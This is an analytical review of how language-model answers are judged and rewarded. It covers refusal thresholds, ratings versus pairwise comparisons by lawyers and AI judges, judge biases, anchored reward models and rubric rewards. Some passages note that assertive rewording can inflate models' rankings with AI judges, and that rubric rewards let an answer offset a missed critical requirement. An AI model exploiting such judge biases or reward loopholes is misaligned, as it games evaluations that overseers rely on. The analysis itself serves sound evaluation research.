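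To reject every available option, a system needs some evidence of what counts as failure. *BOKBO* ("Best of K Bad Options"; Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that generate eight possible actions and carry out the one with the highest score. Without a way to refuse, 8.6% of the actions were unsafe, mostly because the robot used too much force. The researchers trained a small network on examples of safe and unsafe actions, then used separate data to set a threshold for refusing to act. The unsafe share fell to 3.1%, and the robots still acted 80% of the time. Disagreement among the eight candidates was almost unrelated to safety.

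Even here, the standard had to vary by task. A force limit of 50 newtons for every object would have classed 92% of the expert demonstrations with butter as unsafe, so Singh and colleagues set the limits from expert demonstrations of each task. Refusal thresholds also worked better when set for each task. The ketchup task met the 5% target for unsafe actions in only 71% of repeated tests with one threshold for all tasks, while even the worst task met it in 93% with separate thresholds.

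A low error rate is not enough to judge a system that can refuse to answer. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out that a system that always refuses would satisfy the paper's own error guarantee.

### Acceptable answers can still be wrong

A positive score in Rho and Lee's model means that labellers tend to prefer the answer to rejecting it. Their preference depends on what they know and what they expect to happen after a rejection. A labeller who doesn't know that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen may accept an answer that calls the combination "safe at low doses". Another may accept a mediocre answer if the alternative is no answer, but reject it if a pharmacist is available.

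*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes refusal among the written answers being compared. Refusing beats any attempt to answer if the supplied documents don't contain the answer, but loses to any attempt, even an incorrect one, if they do. This is because responses are ranked first by whether they attempt an answer, and only then by correctness. A reward model that learned this rule perfectly would sometimes score a wrong answer above a refusal.

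Developers can set a clearer standard by deciding how heavily to penalise a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and a refusal earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being correct, it earns p − τ on average, so it is worth giving only if p is greater than τ. Some training methods instead give +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this sets the threshold at 50%, which would be far too low for advice about drug interactions.

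Applying such a threshold requires accurate estimates of p. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to predict whether answers from Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, were correct. They trained and calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and tested it with τ at 0.65 and 0.85. On new TriviaQA questions, using the selector instead of the model's own calibrated confidence raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

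The same thresholds did not work on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The selector answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong by automatic grading, so it earned fewer points than a system that refused every question. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently from the reference answers. After the researchers corrected a sample of the grades, the selector's average score was still slightly below zero, but not by enough to rule out a small benefit.

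## How accurately people and AI judges compare and rate

A system that refuses unacceptable answers needs a standard, and at some point a person or an AI has to judge individual answers against it. Ratings can show how good an answer is, which comparisons don't, but many psychologists doubt that ratings are accurate enough for this.

*Is It All Relative?* reviews research on how people judge themselves, their colleagues and their own attitudes. It finds that comparative ratings were more valid than absolute ones, although researchers in these fields rely almost entirely on absolute ratings. It also gives a partly evolutionary explanation of why people may be better at judging others by comparing them. But a high comparative rating in a weak team doesn't show that an employee does the job well.

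### Errors in ratings and in comparisons

As Thurstone noticed, when a judge compares two items, any leniency the judge shows to both cancels out. If different people rate the items separately, the difference in their leniency remains and looks like a difference in quality. Averaging over many raters reduces noise and evens out individual leniency, but it can't remove leniency that the whole group shares.

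Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people and GPT-3.5 rate the same answers from 1 to 7. Both rated about 80% of the answers above the midpoint of 4. People often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time. Raters' standards also change over time. For example, voters on Chatbot Arena became stricter about models that had not changed. Test-takers also introduce error by exaggerating, though labellers rarely have the same motive.

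Comparisons also contain errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. Most pairs gave stable results, but for about a quarter of them, more than 20% of the verdicts differed. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, also favoured the answer it saw first. The majority verdict from 11 repeats matched the majority from all 50 about 95% of the time, so repetition removes much of the noise, but it doesn't remove a preference for the first answer unless the order also changes.

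### Lawyers using both formats

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats on 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a private collection of realistic commercial legal work and included rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for prospective jurors.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers, so that judgments could be checked against a known order. The prompts differed only in the level requested, which applied to six qualities at once, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. The researchers deliberately let the levels overlap so that the comparisons would not be too easy. In a check by GPT-5.4, the excellent answer beat the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer beat the intermediate one in 67.

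Each lawyer alternated between formats from task to task:

- In a rubric task, the lawyer scored three answers, one from each level, against a checklist that legal experts had written for that task. The checklist awarded points for required content and deducted them for faults such as invented facts.
- In a comparison task, the lawyer chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. Ties were not an option.

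The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is based on individual judgments, and a rubric tie counts as half a win. For the rank correlation, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgments on each task to rank the three levels. A task scores 1 if the ranking is correct, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the ranking is reversed. The 0.908 is the average over the 30 tasks.

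Combining judgments turns a modest advantage in accuracy into a large one. Each pair of levels in a task received 17 comparisons on average. If each comparison independently has a 67% chance of being right, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54% chance. The correlation of 0.908 therefore describes the combined judgments of a panel of lawyers, whose individual comparisons went against the intended order a third of the time.

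The advantage of comparisons was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, whose win rates were 55.7% with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics. It is unclear whether these lawyers were less accurate or defined quality differently from the prompts.

### Why the rubrics did badly

When the researchers compared answers from different levels on one rubric item at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the higher-level answer got more points only slightly more often than the lower-level one. In a sample of 84 rubric items, 80% concerned one of the six qualities in the prompts, mostly completeness, so irrelevant items don't fully explain this result. But a checklist item gives equal credit to two answers that both mention a required point, even if one explains it far better.

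Scoring with a rubric is also only one kind of absolute judgment. The lawyers never gave each answer an overall mark out of ten, and those marks might have recovered the order better than adding up rubric points.

The comparisons also had a weakness, because the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of them. To test how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but a new version of the weaker answer was now longer. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

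Suppose being longer adds L to the excellent answer's win rate, being shorter subtracts L, and everything else adds Q. Then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437,

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the advantage over chance went with length, and at equal length the excellent answer would have won about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54% for rubrics, but the figures are hard to compare because the rubric scores may also have depended on length. Nor is a preference for length always a mistake. A longer legal answer may cover more issues, and the new versions may have gained substance along with words.

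### AI graders on the same tasks

The researchers repeated the test with eight AI models as graders. Every model recovered the intended order better with comparisons. The table shows the win rates of five models and the lawyers.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
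| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

These models' high scores on comparisons don't show that they judge legal work better than lawyers do. A program that always chose the longer answer would have scored 99.3%. The two Claude models may also have had an advantage because another Claude model wrote the answers.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guessing because of the deductions. It awarded an average of 9.4 points to intermediate answers, 9.9 to good ones and 10.3 to excellent ones, but its deductions also grew, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Longer answers contain more to fault. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores put the excellent level above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks, compared with 37% when they were included. For the lawyers, removing deductions made little difference.

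Both measures in the study concern how answers are ordered, which is itself a relative judgment. If all three answers to a task were good enough to send to a client, a judge using a rubric could correctly pass them all, but every pair would then tie and the win rate would be 50%, the same as guessing. If all three failed to mention a filing deadline, comparing them would still produce a winner, while a judge using a rubric could record the omission. The researchers had no independent record of which answers were adequate, so the study can't show which format is better at detecting inadequate work.

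### Answers that only sound better

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI judges. They studied "distracted evaluation", in which a judge responds to an appealing feature unrelated to the stated criterion. They used an assertive tone, complicated wording and flattering politeness as the distracting features.

In the first experiment, four open-weight models judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer to add one of the features, with instructions to keep its facts and errors. They counted a flip if the judge preferred the rewritten answer. They ran the test once with direct comparisons and once with separate scores from 1 to 7.

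The second experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. In each pair of answers, both followed all the rules, but one had an added feature. The judges were instructed to consider only the rules, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, comparisons | Ties, scores | Ties, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
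| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, the added features flipped about 35% of the comparisons and 9% of the verdicts based on scores. The three features had almost the same effect, and larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. The judges could declare ties in the comparisons but rarely did.

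The flips don't measure accuracy, because MT-Bench has no correct verdicts to check them against. Some of the responses that originally lost may have been better. Tripathi and colleagues also didn't test a neutral rewrite, so some flips may have come from the change of wording rather than the added feature.

Developers could exploit this weakness. When the researchers gave an assertive tone to the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons. The ranking based on scores changed less.

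### Robust or merely insensitive

The results so far don't distinguish a good judge from one that gives every answer a 6, which would never flip and would always declare a tie. Rounding alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose a judge values answer A at 8.2 and answer B at 7.8, and rewriting B in an assertive tone adds 0.6 to its value. A comparison favours A before the rewrite and B after it. Scores rounded to whole numbers are 8 and 8 both times, which removes the effect of tone but also the real difference between the answers.

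*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) separates these two effects by counting ties on different kinds of answer pairs. Ties between equivalent answers show that a judge has resisted a bias, while ties between answers that differ moderately in quality show that it has become less able to detect such differences.

In a test of the second kind, Tripathi and colleagues paired answers that followed all three formatting rules with answers that broke one, two or three of them. Without added features, the two larger judges usually identified the better answer both when comparing and when scoring, especially when the other answer broke more rules. The researchers then made only the rule-breaking answers more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate when the answer broke one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate as before.

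Rounding can't explain this result, because if tone had counted as much in scoring as in comparison, the scores would also have favoured the wrong answer, or at best tied. Tone seems to have influenced the judges less when they saw one answer at a time. So absolute scoring was robust in this test, but the test covered only two judges, one feature and rules that a program could check.

On less clear-cut tasks, scores miss real differences. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. When it scored the answers separately from 0 to 100, it gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of the pairs. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%.

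In 3,662 of the pairs, the scores tied but reference scores favoured one answer. GPT-5's comparisons agreed with the reference scores on 78.5% of these pairs. Agreement was 66.3% where the reference scores were close and 94.1% where they were far apart. GPT-5's comparisons therefore picked up differences that many of the tied scores had missed. A finer scale might not have helped, since GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available values.

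The small judges in Yagubyan's study also chose winners between answers they scored almost equally, with an average gap of 0.19 to 0.36 points out of ten. Without reference verdicts, we can't tell how many of those choices reflected real differences.

### Different preferences from the same answers

In an early study, Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and pairwise comparisons often give different results. They generated five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions with Alpaca-7B, a small language model. GPT-3.5 rated the answers one at a time and also compared them in pairs, and people did the same for a smaller sample. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied.

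| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Comparison ties, ratings pick a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The formats pick opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format, and reversals were much rarer. Some of GPT-3.5's ties occurred because it was sensitive to the order of the answers. The researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the two answers changed its choice.

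Disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. In a separate test of the comparison format, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's choices against the majority of three others. They found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie. Scored the same way, people's ratings and comparisons agreed about 63% of the time (40.6% full agreement, plus half of the 45.0% where only one format gave a tie). The two formats therefore seem to have disagreed about as often as people using the same format did.

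Comparing and rating may still lead people to value different things. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. The format also had a systematic effect on evaluation. Reward models trained on comparisons showed a larger benefit when people compared the resulting answers than when they rated them.

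### What makes one format more accurate

The size of the quality gap explains part of the conflict. When the gap is large, judges usually identify the better answer whether they compare or rate. When it is small, ratings often tie, and a comparison can reflect either a slight real advantage or an irrelevant one. The legal answers differed moderately in quality, and the lawyers detected the difference when they compared them. In the formatting experiment, the equally good answers differed only in tone and wording.

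The gap can also distort a test of the formats, as a study of image captions shows. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to do three tasks with ten questions each. They rated from 1 to 5 how well captions described their images, compared captions of different images, and compared two captions of the same image. To measure agreement on the ratings, the researchers turned them into preferences and left out ties.

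| Task | Agreement between raters | Average gap in quality | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 85% | 1.39 | 10.2 seconds |
| Comparisons, different images | 95% | 2.57 | 9.5 seconds |
| Comparisons, same image | 90% | 1.16 | 9.5 seconds |

The gaps are calculated from the average ratings in the dataset that supplied the captions. The 1.39 figure is the average gap across all 45 possible pairs of the ten rated captions. The 95% agreement is partly due to easy pairs, with gaps of more than half the length of the scale. The same-image comparisons are a fairer test because their average gap was slightly smaller than in the rating task. People still agreed more on these comparisons than in the rating task. But eight of the 45 rating pairs differed by less than 0.4 points, and none of the same-image pairs were that close. With eight people and ten questions, the study provides only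 weak evidence in favour of comparisons.

Comparisons also saved almost no time here, because people had to read two captions instead of one. They saved much more on the legal tasks, where scoring an answer meant working through a checklist. People may have saved some of that time by taking shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer.

The criterion also matters. A judge can check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs by reading it alone, and a second answer only adds distractions. The persuasiveness of legal writing can't be checked this way, so a second answer helps by giving the judge something to compare the first with. This could explain why scores did better on formatting rules and comparisons did better on legal work, though the two studies also used different judges and different formats for absolute judgments.

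Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, varied the criterion while keeping the same six annotators. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When the annotators rated images from 1 to 5 for visual defects, alpha was 0.39, and on 62% of images the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. When the annotators instead marked the defective regions with a brush, and the researchers calculated the marked share of the image, alpha rose to 0.82.

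The right scale depends on the task. A yes-or-no question about whether the text inside an image was correct gave the lowest alpha, 0.63, because many images had only small spelling errors. A five-point rating gave 0.81, and judging each word separately gave 0.89.

Some judges also lack the knowledge to apply a standard. When the annotators were asked whether an image showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named character, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing them three reference images reduced this to 2.5%. The reference images made the task a kind of comparison, but with fixed, correct examples rather than another model's attempt.

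### How well ratings recover the level

Most of these studies test whether ratings put answers in the right order. Comparisons can already do that, so it is more useful to test how well ratings recover how good each answer is. Landesberg's main experiment gives some evidence on this, although it was designed to test best-of-N sampling. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Overall, its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing by GPT-5's scores found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

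The rest of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. If r is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, then

0.47 = r√(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27√(0.26 × 0.19),

which gives r ≈ 0.53. GPT-5's scores were therefore better at showing which prompts had good answers than at showing which answer to a prompt was best. Landesberg treats the agreement between prompts as misleading, because it doesn't help a system choose among answers to the same prompt. But it is exactly the information that ordinary comparisons leave out, and a system that decides whether to show an answer needs it. A correlation of 0.53 is still too weak to rely on for individual decisions.

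Two sets of ratings can correlate highly and still disagree about which items pass a given mark. In the caption study, the participants' average ratings correlated with the dataset's at 0.93, but they were about 0.4 points lower. With a pass mark of 2.5, six of the ten captions would pass by the dataset's ratings but only two by the participants'. Individual raters differed even more. One caption received three 1s, three 2s and two 5s.

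Adding more raters from the same group would not settle which group is right. A more specific criterion can make people more consistent, but it can also measure the wrong thing. For example, the share of an image marked as defective shows how large the defects are, not how serious. A sixth finger covers few pixels but can ruin a portrait, so someone has to decide which defects are acceptable.

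## Training reward models with absolute reference points

Developers must train a reward model on some absolute judgments if they want it to measure how good an answer is, and not just how it compares with others. They can replace the comparisons with ratings, or keep the comparisons and add some absolute labels, much as psychologists add rating items to forced-choice tests.

### Ratings against comparisons on the same answers

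A fair test of the two formats needs both kinds of judgment about the same answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two answers to each prompt on five-point scales, then choose the better one and grade how much better it was. The differences in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preferences. The comparisons also captured finer distinctions, as annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

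The researchers then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model. They trained the rating models to minimise the squared difference between the model's score and the annotators' rating. This fixes the absolute level of the scores, because adding a constant to accurate scores would increase the error. The table shows the models' RewardBench scores.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
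| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winners only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons (winners only) | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons (weighted by strength) | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well as long as training on comparisons took account of how strong each preference was. Training on ratings first and weighted comparisons second gave the best result. Wang and colleagues raised that score to 94.1 by pushing the model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them. They tried about 30 step sizes, so part of that last gain may be luck.

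The combined model orders answers well, but its scores no longer have a meaningful scale. Scores from the rating models typically stay between 0 and 4, where 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. On RewardBench, the final combined model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. The second stage used only differences between scores, so the scores could move away from the original rating scale. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rating models for filtering data by an absolute threshold and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning.

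### Why a later study favoured ratings

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) used the same data to train reward models from 40 smaller language models (0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters). Training on ratings gave a higher RewardBench score than training on comparisons for 37 of the 40. The average score was about 76 with ratings and 63 with comparisons, a far larger gap than Wang and colleagues found.

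Ahrabian and colleagues trained on comparisons using only which response won, ignoring how strongly it was preferred. That can't explain much of the gap, since weighting by preference strength added only 1.2 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. Training problems are a more likely cause, as Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with comparisons. On ordinary chat, RewardBench's easiest category, the model built from Falcon3-10B scored 95.5% with ratings and 53.1% with comparisons, barely better than guessing. Comparisons contain enough information to do better, because the 70-billion-parameter model scored 97.5% in this category after training only on which response won.

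The comparison models also had less training. They were trained for one pass on 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, or 106 updates. The rating models were trained for two passes on roughly 20,000 rated answers, or about 600 updates. The rating models had a further advantage because the researchers used a set of comparisons to tune the weights of the five rated qualities.

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the format matters less for stronger models, which would reconcile the two studies. In their own results, however, the average gap was larger for models with at least 6 billion parameters (16 points) than for smaller ones (9 points). A much larger model may still do better with so few pairs, since Llama-3.1-70B scored 84.0 as a judge before any of this training.

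Other research is inconclusive. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies in which training on pairs worked better than predicting numerical values, for mathematical reasoning and for ranking speech quality, but notes that the benefits are inconsistent. Ratings look like the safer choice when both the model and the dataset are small. But they can be expensive to collect, as *PaTaRM* (2025) points out, and most existing datasets contain only comparisons. Several methods therefore train on comparisons and a small amount of absolute information at the same time, so that the overall level of the scores doesn't drift.

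### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from a reward model that gives each answer two numbers. The mean, r, is the answer's typical utility, and the standard deviation, s, is larger when people disagree about it. As in Thurstone's account, utilities follow a normal distribution, so the chance that answer A beats answer B is

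P(A beats B) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)].

Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and B has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. A then wins with probability Φ(2/√5), about 81%. Doubling all four numbers and then subtracting 10 from both means gives A a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4, and B a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2, but A's probability of winning stays the same. So when the model also learns variances, comparisons determine neither the level of the scale nor its unit. Fang and colleagues prove this for a single shift and multiplier applied to the whole dataset. If labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, the shift and multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt.

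To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add anchor labels, which record whether an answer's utility is above a low threshold, τ₁, and whether it is above a high one, τ₂. The chance of passing threshold k is

q_k = Φ[(r − τ_k)/s].

Let z_k be the number for which Φ(z_k) = q_k. Then r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂. These are two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂),

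r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(0) is 50%, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The standard deviation is (1 − (−1))/(1 − 0) = 2, and the mean is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1.

A single threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation. If 84% of cases pass −1, the mean is one standard deviation above −1, but it could be 0 with a standard deviation of 1, or 3 with a standard deviation of 4.

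The proof doesn't use the comparisons, so in principle two anchor probabilities for every answer would identify the whole model. The comparisons help in practice because the coarse anchor labels miss small differences, such as the difference between two answers that both pass the higher threshold. Training minimises the comparison loss plus 0.1 times the anchor loss. Fang and colleagues also derive a bound on the estimation error, in which one term shrinks only as the number of anchor labels grows, however many comparisons are added.

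### Gains from anchor labels

Existing preference datasets rarely include labels of this kind, so Fang and colleagues got them from three other AI models. One was a reward model from Skywork. The other two were DeepSeek language models, Pro and Flash, which rated each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for several training datasets and sizes of Llama model.

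| Dataset and model size | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
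| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |

The gains were large on MultiPref, where models did poorly without anchors, and small or absent on HelpSteer2. On another benchmark, PPE-Preference, the gains were less consistent. Skywork anchors raised the accuracy of the 3B model trained on HelpSteer3 from 60.9% to 63.0%, but lowered the accuracy of the one trained on MultiPref from 59.3% to 56.3%.

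Few anchors seem to be necessary. With half of the anchor labels, the 1B models lost little accuracy and still outperformed nearly all the models without anchors. In a simulation with known utilities, though, more anchors kept improving the results. The anchored model also outperformed the one without anchors even with up to 40% of the labels corrupted.

Better accuracy on RewardBench doesn't show that the anchors set the absolute level of the rewards, because the benchmark tests only whether a model ranks responses correctly. The anchored models may have improved just by learning from the scoring models' judgments. The Skywork model itself scored 93.1% on RewardBench, well above the models trained on its labels. A useful control would train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the Skywork model's verdicts added as extra comparisons. If that model improved as much, the absolute form of the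 labels would not explain the gain. The simulation is better evidence that anchors set the level, because the anchored model recovered the true means and standard deviations.

The labels also differ from those in the theorem, which assumes that an answer's utility varies from one judgment to the next, so that the answer passes a threshold only some of the time. In the experiments on real data, a scoring model gave each answer a single score, which fixed its label as pass or fail. The information the anchors add about s therefore mostly reflects how hard the scoring model's labels are to predict, and only the comparisons reflect how much people disagree.

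Knowing s can still help developers choose an answer. Fang and colleagues found that best-of-N worked better when they ranked answers by a low quantile of utility instead of the mean. Suppose one answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the higher mean, but its 10th percentile is −1.56, compared with −0.14 for the second. A cautious developer would choose the second. Ranking by a quantile doesn't require the right level either.

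### Labels of good, normal and bad

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) ties scores to words instead of thresholds on another model's scores. A language model reads one answer and assigns a probability to each whole-number score from 1 to 9. The answer's reward is the average score, weighted by these probabilities. For a pair of answers, training raises the chance that the preferred answer gets the higher score. If the preferred answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the other is equally likely to get a 6 or a 4, this chance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

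Even on a scale with fixed ends, comparing two answers does not determine their absolute scores. Scores of 9 and 8 for the two wine stain answers fit the comparison as well as scores of 2 and 1. Training on comparisons alone also pushes every winner's score towards 9 and every loser's towards 1, even when both answers are dangerous or both are excellent.

The method therefore labels each answer good (a score of 7–9), normal (4–6) or bad (1–3). If both ibuprofen answers are labelled bad, the better one should score 2 or 3 and the worse one 1 or 2. The stain answers, both labelled good, should score at least 7. In a first version, when two answers had different labels, training stopped pushing their scores apart once both were in the right range. The final version keeps pushing them apart by widening the range of score pairs that count as correct. It can also be trained on a mixture of labelled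 answers and ordinary comparisons.

The table shows the effect of the labels on two models' accuracy, with training data from public preference datasets.

| Benchmark | 32B, no labels | 32B, labels | 72B, no labels | 72B, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| PPE-Preference | 63.9 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| PPE-Correctness | 66.1 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| RMB | 75.6 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 74.2 |

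The labels helped most on PPE-Correctness, where answers are objectively right or wrong, but reduced accuracy on RewardBench. The paper attributes the mixed results to noise in the labels, because an AI model assigned them for this general data and people made only simple corrections.

These benchmarks again measure how a model ranks answers, but other tests in the paper measure the level of its scores. One test grouped the scores into bad, normal and good and compared them with checked labels. Using labels in training cut the 32B model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Accuracy in this test rose from 81.0% to 90.9%. Accuracy here probably means the share of answers placed in the right group, since accuracy on ordinary RewardBench pairs fell.

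Experts also picked 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones. Without the labels, the 32B model generally scored the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5, perhaps because a language model already associates higher numbers with better work. With the labels, it mostly scored the good answers between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3.

A test on role-playing conversations used more careful labels from people. The researchers trained 7B models on 31,000 labelled role-play examples and as many unlabelled general ones. Models trained without the labels chose an answer that was not bad for 56.1% of the questions, and models trained with them did so for 59.3%, compared with just over 30% for a random choice.

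### What makes an anchor absolute

Fang and colleagues set their thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in the training data, so a quarter of the answers fall below the lower threshold and a quarter pass the higher one, however good they are. If every answer in the dataset were dangerous, a quarter would still count as high quality.

These thresholds work like the norm group for a personality test, placing every answer on one scale. A developer can then check whether a model's medical answers are worse than its cleaning answers, or pick the best 10% of answers across all prompts, neither of which is possible with ordinary comparisons. An answer that passes the higher threshold is better than about three-quarters of that dataset, but it may still not be good enough to show to a user.

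Skywork's reward models learn from comparisons, so how high they score one prompt's answers relative to another's depends on how the network happened to generalise. Anchors taken from such a model are uncertain for the same reason. The DeepSeek models rated answers on a scale from "very poor" to "excellent", which refers to quality. A developer could keep that reference to quality by setting the threshold at a stated rating instead of a percentile.

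Even then, a single total can hide a serious fault. Fang and colleagues give factual correctness a quarter of the weight, so an answer that scores 1 for correctness and 10 for everything else gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.75 out of 10. A developer who wants every accepted answer to be correct needs a separate threshold for correctness.

Labels such as "good" and "perfectly helpful" are absolute in meaning, but each labeller decides what standard an answer must meet to earn them. Labellers also set their own standard when they use the outside option, because each decides what to reject. To apply a criterion standard, a developer has to write down the requirement and check each answer against it.

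### Rubrics as rewards

When a rubric serves as a reward, a language model usually checks which of the rubric's requirements an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rubrics as a middle ground between rigid automatic checks and opaque overall judgments. Because the requirements don't depend on other answers, all the answers to a prompt can fail.

The usual reward is the share of available points. If sᵢ is 1 when an answer meets requirement i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the requirement's weight, then

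R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose the rubric for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen gives 5 points for the bleeding warning, 2 for naming another painkiller, 2 for suggesting a pharmacist and 1 for plain language. An answer that calls ibuprofen safe at low doses can meet the last three requirements and score 0.5, the same as an answer that gives only the warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can make up for missing a critical requirement by meeting easier ones. As one alternative, it considers grouping requirements so that an answer earns points only if it meets every requirement in the group. If the warning and the pharmacist form one group worth 7 points, the answer that calls ibuprofen safe scores 0.3.

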